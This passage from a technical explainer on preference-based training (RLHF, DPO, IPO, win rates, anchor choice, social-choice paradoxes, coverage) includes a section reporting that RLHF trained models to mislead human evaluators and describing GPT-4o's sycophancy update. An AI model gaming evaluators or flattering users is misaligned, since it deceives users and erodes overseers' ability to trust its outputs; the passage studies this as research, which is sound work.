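To collect that information, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They then trained on the amounts instead of on wins and losses. In one test, annotators also said which they preferred overall of two models that differed on just three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for DPO.

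With ordinary model training the gains were smaller. The two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often on held-out pairs (51.6% against 51.1%). Weighting the pairs by willingness to pay widened the gap (56.7% against 52.8%). DPO did better on pairs that differed only in style. Nobody paid, so the amounts are an imperfect measure of value, but they seem to contain information that win/loss labels lack.

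Pooling labels from people who disagree can also favor the response with the lower average value. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user values responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and prefers one response to another with probability σ(k × difference in value). Suppose that k = 10, that 60% of users value A above B by 0.2, and that the other 40% value B above A by 0.8. Annotators drawn from this population prefer A about 53% of the time, even though B's average value is 0.2 higher.

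More labels would not change this result if each user supplies only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited users, no method can then guarantee high average value. For k = 10, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average. This is a worst case, and methods may do much better on real populations.

### Errors that annotators miss

Zhang and Ranganath's result applies only when the preference data are the sole source of information. A model can therefore have an excellent win rate while giving false answers that annotators don't notice.

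*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found this on tasks with known right answers. RLHF raised human approval by up to 9.4 percentage points on question answering and by 14.3 on programming, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators also became more likely to confidently mark wrong answers as correct. The researchers could see the problem because they measured correctness independently of the evaluators.

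OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example from a deployed product. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, its tests of the model's behaviour before launch generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had concerns about the model's tone and style, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in hands-on testing. OpenAI adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

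*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a constraint that prevents the model from agreeing with users' stated positions more after training than before. A trainer who adds this constraint makes their own judgement that extra agreement is bad even when annotators reward it. Win rate is a poor guide to whether that judgement is right.

### RLHF and IPO in terms of win rate

Several methods aim for an h-win rate with a KL penalty. For RLHF under Bradley–Terry, h is the logit, so the h-win rate is the average log-odds of beating the anchor. Changing the anchor shifts these log-odds by the same amount for every response, so RLHF can train a policy without sampling responses from an anchor.

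Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a wider family of objectives, which they call ΨPO. It maximises

E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′ | x) ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with y drawn from the policy and y′ from μ, the sampling distribution of the comparisons. The function Ψ does the job of h, and μ serves as the anchor. The argument that gave the RLHF target in closed form works here as well, with the average of Ψ in place of the score:

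π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′ | x) ) ] / β )

where the average is over y′ from μ. Setting Ψ to the logit gives the RLHF target when Bradley–Terry holds. Azar and colleagues also study the simplest option, Ψ(p) = p, under the name identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its target is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( s(x,y)/β )

where s(x,y) is again the average probability that annotators prefer y to a response from μ.

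In the example with responses A, B and C, s is 0.73 for A, 0.583 for B and 0.42 for C if μ is the starting model. The targets are then as follows.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| IPO, β = 1 | 12.5% | 32.4% | 55.1% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 51.0% | 35.3% | 13.8% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

The same β allows different amounts of change under the two methods. Since s lies between 0 and 1, IPO can multiply the odds of one response over another by at most e^(1/β), or about 2.7 at β = 1. The logit has no upper limit, so the multiplier under RLHF has none either.

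Azar and colleagues chose a bounded function because the logit grows without limit as a preference nears certainty. The logit increases slightly more when a preference rises from 99% to 99.9% than when it rises from 50% to 90%. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the logit is infinite and the losing response gets zero probability at every β, so the KL penalty has no effect. IPO avoids this. With two equally likely responses and unanimous annotators, s is 0.75 for the winner and 0.25 for the loser. The target then gives the winner a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

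Unanimous labels are common in small samples even when annotators disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer the first response, three annotators chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF partly avoids the problem in practice because its reward models underfit such labels.

IPO trains on fixed pairs instead of maximising s by sampling from the policy. Its loss pulls the difference between the winner's and loser's log(π/π_ref) towards 1/(2β). Zhang and Ranganath therefore count ΨPO as direct optimisation of win rate, but not the IPO loss, even though it has the same target.

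### How a weak anchor blunts the goal

Suppose two responses beat a weak anchor 98% and 99% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, their odds against the anchor are 49 and 99, so the odds of the second response beating the first are 99/49 ≈ 2.02. Annotators who compare the two directly will therefore prefer the second 67% of the time, even though their win rates against the anchor differ by only one percentage point.

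Because the gap is small, IPO with β = 0.1 and the weak anchor raises the odds of the second response over the first by a factor of only e^0.1, or about 1.1. If the anchor always gave the first response instead, the two average preferences would be 50% and 67%, and the factor would be about 5.4.

In theory the logit undoes the compression, because it recovers the same score difference whatever the anchor. But a trainer has to estimate the two probabilities from labels. With both so close to 100%, each response needs nearly 1,200 comparisons with the weak anchor before the one-point gap is two standard errors from zero. About 30 direct comparisons of the two responses would be enough to show which is better.

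A very strong anchor causes the same problem. If one response beats it 1% of the time and another beats it 2% of the time, the second also wins about 67% of direct comparisons with the first.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of anchor, the model all others are compared against, affects model rankings. The study used 750 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2.0 and made each of 22 models the anchor in turn. It compared each ranking with one based on all pairs of models, using Kendall's τ, a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. With the language model DeepSeek-v3 as judge, the best anchor was a mid-level model, Gemma 3 27B, with a τ of 0.957. The worst was the strongest model in the set, OpenAI's o3, at 0.818. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weaker models, did little better at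 0.827.

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts give almost no information about how the other models compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. To detect that one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts, an evaluator would need about 1,370 prompts with o3 or 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark's 750.

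These results concern evaluation, but a similar problem can arise during training. The anchor is often the starting model, which becomes weaker relative to the policy as training succeeds. The win rate against it may therefore distinguish responses well at the start but hardly at all by the end. One way to address this is to train the anchor too, which turns training into a game between two models.

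### Whether optimising win rate works in practice

Zhang and Ranganath identify two theoretical advantages of training directly on h-win rate. Any improvement in the objective is an improvement in h-win rate, and the policy that maximises the objective has the highest possible h-win rate. The DPO loss lacks the first guarantee, and fine-tuning on winners lacks both. A KL penalty weakens both guarantees. The objective may then improve because the KL divergence falls, even if the win rate doesn't rise, and the optimum has the highest h-win rate only among policies no further from π_ref than it is.

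They tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model from 2023, using two public datasets, OpenAssistant conversations and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. To know the true preferences exactly, they trained a judge model, replaced the human labels with its preferences, and used the same judge to measure win rates on 100 test prompts. The judge matched the original labels only 68.8% of the time on an evaluation set, but this matters little because the experiment defined the judge's preferences as the true ones.

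Zhang and Ranganath then trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They tried three choices of h (identity, log and logit), four values of β from 0.001 to 1, and three sources of preference probabilities: a Bradley–Terry reward model, a second judge that compared pairs without assuming Bradley–Terry, and the true judge, or "oracle". This made 72 combinations across both datasets.

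No choice of h or β was consistently best. On the Anthropic data, ordinary RLHF with β = 0.001 achieved the best win rate over the starting model, 70.5%. On OpenAssistant, the same β gave 62.1%, and RLHF did best with β = 0.1, at 66.7%. Several other combinations matched or nearly matched these figures.

Zhang and Ranganath used the closed-form targets to predict how well each method should do. Fine-tuning on winners came close to its prediction, as did DPO with larger values of β, but RLHF fell well short. Using the oracle's preferences in the logit objective made the results worse, which suggests that an inaccurate reward model did not cause the shortfall.

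In 19 of the 72 combinations, the trained model lost to its starting point more often than it won. In one of these, which used the oracle with h(p) = p and β = 1 on the Anthropic data, the trained model won 45.1% of the time. The exact optimum of that objective cannot win less than half the time, because it raises the probability of responses with above-average s and lowers that of the rest. The failure therefore seems to come from the optimisation rather than the choice of target.

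A further test kept the objective's optimum fixed and changed only the noise in training. RLHF normally leaves out the anchor's score, which is constant for each prompt. The test added it back as an estimate from a single sampled response, which makes training noisier. With β = 0.001 on the Anthropic data, the noisier version won 51.8% of the time and the normal one 70.5%. But with β = 0.1 on OpenAssistant, the noisier version won more often, 73.1% against 66.7%.

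Training loss predicted win rate better than any of the design choices. Its rank correlation with win rate had a p-value of about 0.00008, compared with 0.13 for β and 0.97 for the source of preferences. Differences between choices of h were not significant either. Losses under different h and β are on different scales, so the pooled correlation is a rough measure. Still, it fits the other results, in which win rate depended more on how well PPO optimised an objective than on which objective it was.

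This weakens the practical case for optimising win rate directly, at least with these tools. Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge that their theory and experiments conflict. The theory favours RLHF, then DPO, then fine-tuning on winners, but ease of optimisation reverses that order. They recommend running RLHF with several random seeds, and choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by measured win rate instead of loss. The second recommendation requires only a way to measure win rate, so it applies even if direct optimisation remains difficult.

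The experiments used one small model and one algorithm, and newer results are more encouraging. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, a method for preferences that need not follow Bradley–Terry. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

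These gains are hard to credit to the objective alone, because the method also trains on responses from a stronger teacher model. Removing the teacher's responses lowered the win rate by between 6 and 10 percentage points, as did each of two other changes. Varying the number of responses sampled from the model itself changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points.

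## When the choice of competitor changes which response is best

For some kinds of preferences, the same response does best against every competitor, so the choice of competitors doesn't matter. For others, making a poor response more common in the data can change which of two good responses ranks higher.

### When every anchor favours the same response

Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley–Terry, the highest-scoring response has the best win rate against every anchor, because a response's chance of beating any opponent rises with its score.

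A condition weaker than Bradley–Terry is enough. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) calls preferences "strongly transitive" if the responses can be ranked so that, for any three, annotators prefer the highest to the lowest at least as often as they prefer the highest to the middle or the middle to the lowest. If annotators prefer A to B two-thirds of the time and B to C two-thirds of the time, strong transitivity requires that they prefer A to C at least two-thirds of the time, while Bradley–Terry requires exactly four-fifths.

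When preferences are strongly transitive, a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, and so against every mixture of opponents. Chen and colleagues apply this to IPO, which raises a response's probability according to its average chance of beating a response drawn from the sampling distribution μ. If the starting policy is uniform, IPO never reverses the ranking, whatever μ is.

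But μ still affects how sharply IPO separates the responses. In the earlier example with scores exp(r) of 4, 2 and 1, the starting model produces A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. With that model as μ and β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by 4.3 and the odds of B over C by 5.1. If μ instead contains 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, the two factors swap, so better competitors increase the separation between the two best responses and reduce it between the two worst.

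Chen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases where a few good responses score well above a long tail of bad ones, as is plausibly true of the responses a language model can write. In these cases, moving probability in μ towards the higher-ranked responses widens the gaps between the good ones. For instance, if 10 responses out of 1,000 have scores at least 6 above all the others, the result covers any two of the 10 whose scores differ by 0.1, which means the better one is preferred only 52.5% of the time. The trained policy discriminates better between good responses but gives less varied answers.

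RLHF and DPO don't have this dependence if Bradley–Terry holds exactly.

### A response that beats every rival but comes second

Suppose a chatbot has three possible responses to a question. Response 1 is a bulleted list, response 2 is a clear paragraph and response 3 is a clumsy paragraph. Suppose also that 55% of annotators like lists and rank response 1 first, while the other 45% dislike lists and rank it last. In both groups, 95% prefer the clear paragraph to the clumsy one. Response 1 therefore beats each of the others 55% of the time, and response 2 wins 95% of the time against response 3.

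Response 1 is a Condorcet winner, meaning a majority prefers it to each rival. These preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, under which response 1 would beat response 3 about 96% of the time. They also violate strong transitivity, because annotators prefer 2 to 3 more often than they prefer 1 to 3.

The best response now depends on the opponent:

| Opponent | Response 1 wins | Response 2 wins |
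|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 50% | 45% |
| Response 2 | 55% | 50% |
| Response 3 | 55% | 95% |

Response 1 does better by 5 percentage points against the first two opponents, but response 2 does better by 40 points against the third. Writing μ₃ for the share of response 3 in the samples, the difference between the averages is

s₂ − s₁ = 0.40 μ₃ − 0.05 (1 − μ₃) = 0.45 μ₃ − 0.05

This is positive whenever μ₃ is above one ninth. If more than one sample in nine is a clumsy paragraph, the clear paragraph has the higher win rate, even though most annotators prefer the list.

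The effect on a trained policy can be large. For example, we can train with IPO at β = 0.1, starting from a model that gives all three responses equal probability. If response 3 makes up 5% of the samples and the other two share the rest equally, the trained policy produces response 1 55% of the time and response 2 41% of the time. If all three are equally common in the samples and the annotators' preferences stay the same, it produces response 1 26% of the time and response 2 71% of the time.

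It isn't obvious that response 1 should come first, since nearly half the annotators like it least and response 2 is a reasonable compromise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this kind of averaging as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement, which some developers may want. It is harder to defend making the choice between the list and the clear paragraph depend on the frequency of a third response that only about 2% of annotators rank first.

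The threshold also depends on the function h. If the trainer averages the log-odds of winning instead of the probabilities, response 2's near-certain wins over response 3 count for more, and the threshold falls from 11.1% to about 6.8%.

### How far better sampling can help

Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution μ guarantees that IPO ranks the Condorcet winner first, provided μ gives every response some chance of appearing. For any such μ, they construct a set of preferences on which IPO fails to do so.

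In the list example, if response 1 beats each rival 51% of the time instead of 55%, the threshold for μ₃ drops from one ninth to one forty-fifth. A narrower majority lowers the threshold further, so however rare response 3 is, some preferences will rank response 2 first.

A trainer who can choose μ after seeing the preferences can always rank the Condorcet winner first, if one exists. Drawing nearly all the samples from the winner is enough, because the winner beats its own copies half the time and every rival beats it less than half the time. Chen and colleagues extend this to preferences with no Condorcet winner, using the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. Some μ gives every member of the set a higher probability than any response outside it.

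The difficulty is that the trainer has to know the winner in order to choose the samples. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences from earlier comparisons, but leave the method to future work. They add that the required distributions are not contrived, since they favour better responses, which a well-trained model already writes more often. In the list example, a model that rarely writes clumsy paragraphs would meet the requirement. But if only a narrow majority prefers the winner, the distribution may have to be much more lopsided than any ordinary model would produce.

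Ranking all the responses correctly is harder than finding the best one. Among ten responses, the best might beat each of the others 51% of the time, while each of the others beats every response below it 99% of the time. If nearly all the samples are copies of the worst response, the eight in the middle win about 99% of the time and the best wins only about 51%, so the best response ranks ninth by win rate.

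For some transitive preferences, no sampling distribution produces the right order. Chen and colleagues prove this with four responses, and the following preferences are another example. Each entry is the probability that annotators prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Response 2 | – | 80% | 70% |
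| Response 3 | – | – | 55% |

Response 1 does 10 points better than response 2 against opponents 1 and 2, and 10 points worse against opponents 3 and 4, so it comes out ahead only if at least half the samples are responses 1 and 2. Response 3 does 5 points better than response 4 against opponents 3 and 4, but 10 points worse against opponents 1 and 2, so it comes out ahead only if at least two thirds of the samples are responses 3 and 4. No distribution satisfies both conditions.

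When preferences are cyclic, there is not even a best response to recover. Suppose annotators prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each two times in three. If half the samples are response 1 and the rest are split equally between 2 and 3, response 3 ranks first because it usually beats the most common opponent.

It is unclear how common these problems are. Chen and colleagues built preferences from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses on several attributes. For each pair of responses, they picked an attribute at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. The final data contained 4,924 strongly transitive sets of four responses and only 118 cyclic ones. These counts are weak evidence that the choice of competitors rarely changes the order, because the selection leaves out sets that are transitive without being strongly transitive,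 which is the pattern in the list example.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit returns when the model is wrong

Reward models and DPO fit scores to individual labels without computing the averages that IPO uses. Pukdee and colleagues show what the fit recovers when no scores reproduce the preferences. Apart from constants that don't affect the solution, the Bradley–Terry loss equals

E[ KL( annotators' preference ‖ fitted preference ) ]

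where the average is over pairs of responses, and each pair counts in proportion to how often the data compare it. The two preferences in the formula are the actual and fitted probabilities that the first response wins. The fit is therefore a projection: of all the preferences that Bradley–Terry can represent, it returns the set closest to the actual ones under this weighting.

If Bradley–Terry holds, the right scores make every divergence zero, so the weights have no effect. If it doesn't hold, reducing the error on one pair increases the error on another, and the weights determine how the fit balances these errors. In the list example, with unlimited data and a model that can assign any three scores, the fits are as follows.

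| Pair | Annotators | Fit, equal shares | Fit, response 3 at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 55% | 39% | 53% |
| 1 over 3 | 55% | 71% | 76% |
| 2 over 3 | 95% | 79% | 74% |

With equal shares, each fitted probability is wrong by about 16 percentage points, and the fit reverses the majority preference between responses 1 and 2. When response 3 is rare, the fit is nearly right about responses 1 and 2, and most of the error is in the pairs that contain response 3.

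The one-ninth threshold applies here too. Chen and colleagues show that at any DPO optimum, each response's fitted chance of beating a random sample from μ must equal its actual chance, s. The same is true of a reward model trained on the same pairs. A higher score means a higher fitted chance, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as s. This assumes that each pair consists of two independent draws from μ.

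If someone selects the pairs in another way, the ranking can differ from s. For example, the trainer might compare responses 1 and 2 only with response 3. The fit then matches both comparisons exactly, but it implies that annotators prefer response 2 to response 1 about 94% of the time, when the true figure is 45%.

Collecting more labels from the same source doesn't remove the compromise, even with infinite data. Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is the same for every μ only if Bradley–Terry holds exactly. If μ puts nearly all its weight on two responses, the fit must reproduce the preference between those two almost perfectly. A single set of scores that is optimal for every μ must do this for every pair, so the preferences must follow Bradley–Terry.

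### Pooling annotators with different aims

The list example combined preferences from two groups who disagreed about lists. Which group an annotator belonged to is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, and passing influences on their judgement.

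They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fit to pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, which here is the average probability that annotators prefer a response to the alternatives. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear in the data and that the reward model can assign any scores. The Borda count is then s with a uniform μ. If some responses appear more often, the same argument gives a Borda count that weights opponents by their frequency.

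One of their worked cases has three alternatives, called X, Y and Z here:

- X is worth 10 to 60% of annotators and 0 to the rest.
- Y is worth 3 to 90% of annotators, including everyone who likes X, and 1 to the rest.
- Z is worth 2 to everyone.

X has the highest average value, at 6, compared with 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z. Annotators also prefer X to each of the others 60% of the time. But they prefer Y to Z 90% of the time, so the Borda counts are 0.57 for X, 0.60 for Y and 0.33 for Z, and the reward model gives Y the highest score. Average value and majority preference both favour X, so ranking Y first is harder to defend as a compromise than the result in the list example.

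In a frequency-weighted count, Y leads only if Z makes up more than a quarter of the samples, and without Z, X would win.

Voting theorists have long known that the winner of a Borda count can depend on which alternatives are available. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. The Borda count, which adds up each colour's pairwise wins, gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five like blue best. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two.

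Voters can also manipulate this rule, which Siththaranjan and colleagues identify as a risk for RLHF. If the three people who like blue dishonestly rank red last, the totals become blue 6, green 5 and red 4, so blue wins. Annotators who know how a developer will use their labels could similarly reject a strong rival to their favourite response, even when it is compared with a response they like less.

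*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that adding similar options can also change a Borda winner. With language models, the effect depends on how the trainer handles duplicates. If a model writes the clumsy paragraph 10% of the time, it doesn't matter whether that is one text or twenty paraphrases, because together they still make up 10% of the samples. But if the trainer samples many responses, removes exact duplicates and gives every remaining text equal weight, the twenty paraphrases count twenty times as much as a single text would.

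Disagreement doesn't always have these effects. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks responses by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, independently of the others. Preferences are then also strongly transitive, so the choice of competitors doesn't affect the order. Ordinary inattention may come close to meeting this condition. The theorem doesn't cover disagreement about particular features, such as lists, because it makes opinions of some responses vary much more than opinions of others.

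Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to test the effect of pooling comparisons made with different aims. In the original data, a reward model can often infer the annotator's aim from the prompt. To hide the aim, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite one. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. They tested these on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response.

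| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label ended up between the other two. That fits the Borda result, but almost any way of averaging the two aims would also produce a model in between. A separate simulation tested the theorem more directly and found that when hidden context affected only some of the alternatives, the learned scores closely matched the Borda count and departed from the average value.

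They also tried a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response, with a wider range where there is more disagreement. Judging responses by the low end of the range cut the preference for harmful responses to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. This makes the reward model more cautious where aims conflict, but it doesn't remove the effect of the sampling distribution.

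*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda theorem requires unrestricted reward functions, and that no linear reward model can implement the Borda count in general. Real reward models are large networks, which are far more flexible than linear models but still can't assign every response an arbitrary score.

### Whether sparse labels avoid the problem

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well in practice if it can fail to put a Condorcet winner first. They answer that developers rarely collect several labels for the same pair. The paper's analysis assumes that for each prompt, exactly one annotator labels every pair of responses, so the observed preference for each pair is either 0% or 100%.

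Under this assumption, they prove that the reward model ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever the labels contain one. If the labels are consistent with a full ranking, the reward model also recovers that ranking. Since every response takes part in the same number of comparisons, the reward model ranks responses by their number of wins. A Condorcet winner therefore comes first, because it wins all its comparisons and every other response loses at least one.

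The assumption fits some data collection methods better than others. Xiao and colleagues cite an OpenAI procedure in which labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produces 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Many public datasets have only one pair per prompt. For these datasets the theorem holds trivially, because the winner of the only comparison is the Condorcet winner.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns the winner in the collected labels, which may differ from the response most people prefer. In the list example, if a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, response 1 wins both of its comparisons only 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30% of the time. Response 2 wins both of its comparisons 43% of the time, and the labels form a cycle about a quarter of the time. The theorem holds in every case, yet the reward model ranks response 2 first more often than response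 1.

Having one annotator label all three pairs helps. Response 1 then wins both of its comparisons 55% of the time, because that share of annotators likes lists. But the labels for the prompt still reflect one person's taste.

A reward model also doesn't learn about each prompt separately. If a thousand users ask nearly the same question and get similar answers, the model may treat their comparisons as repeats of a single comparison. About 55% of the labels will favour the list over the clear paragraph, so the model is again fitting a fraction, even though each pair has only one label. Reward models are supposed to generalise this way, but it brings back the conditions under which the Borda result applies.

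*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses this kind of merging. A reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, then computes a score from it. Two responses with the same representation must get the same score, so the model can learn only an average of the preferences that involve them.

Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's loss above its theoretical minimum is the sum of two parts, one from merging responses that annotators distinguish and one from preferences between the remaining groups that no set of scores can fit. In a three-way cycle, a representation that merges two of the responses predicts 50% for a pair on which annotators split two to one. A representation that separates all three removes this error, but the model must then fit the full cycle, which no set of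 scores can do.

In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, the loss from merging fell and the loss from inconsistent preferences rose as representations became more detailed. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A more capable reward model may therefore merge fewer labels, but it will also encounter more disagreements that a single score can't represent.

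Xiao and colleagues call the agreement between RLHF and the Condorcet condition "largely incidental", a result of developers saving money on labels. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they propose replacing those labels with one that records the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the list example, response 1 beats two others, response 2 beats one and response 3 beats none, so the ranking is correct no matter how often a model would write response 3.

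This method requires each pair to count equally, and it treats a 55% majority the same as a 95% majority. It also requires enough labels to identify the majority. For a 55–45 split, identifying it correctly 95% of the time takes about 270 labels per pair.

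## Responses the comparisons do not cover

Even if annotators' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, training can still produce the wrong scores for responses that rarely or never appear in the comparisons. Errors on these responses barely affect the training loss, but they matter once the trained policy starts generating those responses.

### The coverage ratio

Coverage is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y, where π is a policy and μ is the sampling distribution. A larger number means worse coverage. If the policy can produce a response that μ never produces, the ratio is infinite.

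Suppose a response has probability 0.001 under μ and 0.5 under the trained policy, a ratio of 500. Suppose also that true scores run from 0 to 1 and that the reward model's mean squared error on responses from μ is 0.0001, which is a root-mean-square error of 0.01. If all the error falls on the rare response, the squared error there is 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1, and the score is wrong by about 0.32. The policy produces this response half the time, so the estimate of the policy's average reward is wrong by about 0.16.

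No other arrangement of the errors could do much worse. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error in the policy's average reward by

√( E[ (π(y|x)/μ(y|x))² ] ) × √(mean squared error on the data)

where the average E is over responses from μ. If the policy's other responses keep their relative frequencies from μ, the first factor is √250.25 ≈ 15.8 and the bound is again about 0.16. Trainers can't normally compute the second factor, because preference labels don't reveal the true scores.

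A change in prompts makes the problem worse. Tang and colleagues show that the first factor is at most the product of one coefficient for prompts and another for responses. If coding questions make up 10% of the prompts in the data but 50% in use, the prompt coefficient is about 1.67. If the response ratios are the same on every prompt, the bound rises from 0.16 to 0.26.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF

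Song and colleagues distinguish two coverage conditions, both for the case where μ is the reference policy π_ref. Global coverage requires that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be at most some constant C for every policy π. Since a policy could always give the same response, π_ref must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. This is an extreme requirement for a language model, because if there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses, at least one has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ or less, and C must be at least 10⁵⁰⁰.

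Global coverage requires the comparisons to cover the responses of every possible policy. Local coverage requires this only for policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is below a chosen limit. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF.

The counterexample for DPO has three responses. Suppose A and B are equally good, and π_ref writes each half the time and never writes C. The best policy π* then does the same. Now take a policy π that writes A and B 45.2% of the time each and C 9.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards of A and B are each 0.01 lower than under π*, so the mean squared error on π_ref's responses is 0.0001, as in the first example. But KL(π ‖ π_ref) contains the term 0.095 × log(0.095/0), which is infinite, so the RLHF objective for π is minus infinity, however good C is.

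The DPO loss does not reflect the problem because it depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, which are the same as under π*. A policy that wrote C 99% of the time and split the rest equally between A and B would have the same loss. Song and colleagues exclude such large shifts by requiring the implicit rewards themselves, not just their differences, to be nearly right. DPO can fail even under this stricter condition, and they prove a similar result for IPO.

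RLHF calculates its KL penalty on responses the policy generates, so a policy that wrote C would incur the penalty. The formula for the best policy also limits how far it can move. If r̂ is the learned score, then

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r̂(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

If every score is between −R′ and R′, each term on the right is at most R′/β in size. The log ratio is therefore at most 2R′/β, and so is the KL divergence, because it is an average of log ratios. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 20.

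Song and colleagues use this limit to prove their main result. Let J(π) be the RLHF objective calculated with the true scores, and let ε be the mean squared error of the learned scores on π_ref's responses. Then, up to constant factors,

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ C_local √ε

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ C_global √ε

where C_local is the largest ratio among policies with a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β, and C_global is the largest among all policies. C_local is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller.

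But a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small C_local. The policy in the ratio-500 example has a KL divergence of about 2.8 from μ. A policy that produces some response 1% of the time could have about the same divergence even if that response were over 10¹²¹ times rarer under π_ref. Local coverage is therefore an assumption about π_ref that real language models may not meet for every policy within the limit. The formula above gives a more useful guarantee for the exact RLHF optimum, whose ratio to π_ref is at most e^(2R′/β). With R′ = 1, this bound is about 7.4 for β = 1 but nearly 500 million for β = 0.1.

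The infinite KL divergence is also unrealistic, because a language model gives every response some positive probability. If π_ref gave C a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the divergence in the counterexample would be about 10.6. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty would be about 1.1, still over a hundred times the error of 0.01 in the implicit rewards.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, find a related problem even when π_ref gives every response positive probability. They assume that each response appears in only one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. No other comparison then contradicts a label, so the DPO loss pushes the losers' probabilities towards zero at any β. The loss only requires the winners to keep some positive probability, so the policy can put nearly all its probability on responses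 that never appear in the data.

Both results show that the DPO loss permits bad policies, but whether training produces one depends on the starting model, the optimiser and how the network generalises.

### What the separation assumes

The comparison between RLHF and DPO assumes that Bradley–Terry holds and that both methods learn scores accurate on average over π_ref's responses. If the scores were accurate for every possible response, the two methods would have the same optimum. Song and colleagues call accuracy on every response unrealistic, since supervised learning can at best guarantee accuracy on responses like those in its data.

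The argument also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded for every response, including those it has never seen. Otherwise, the reward model could score C so highly that RLHF would fail on the same counterexample. The assumption is reasonable because trainers commonly clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward has no comparable bound, because log(π/π_ref) can grow indefinitely as π_ref approaches zero.

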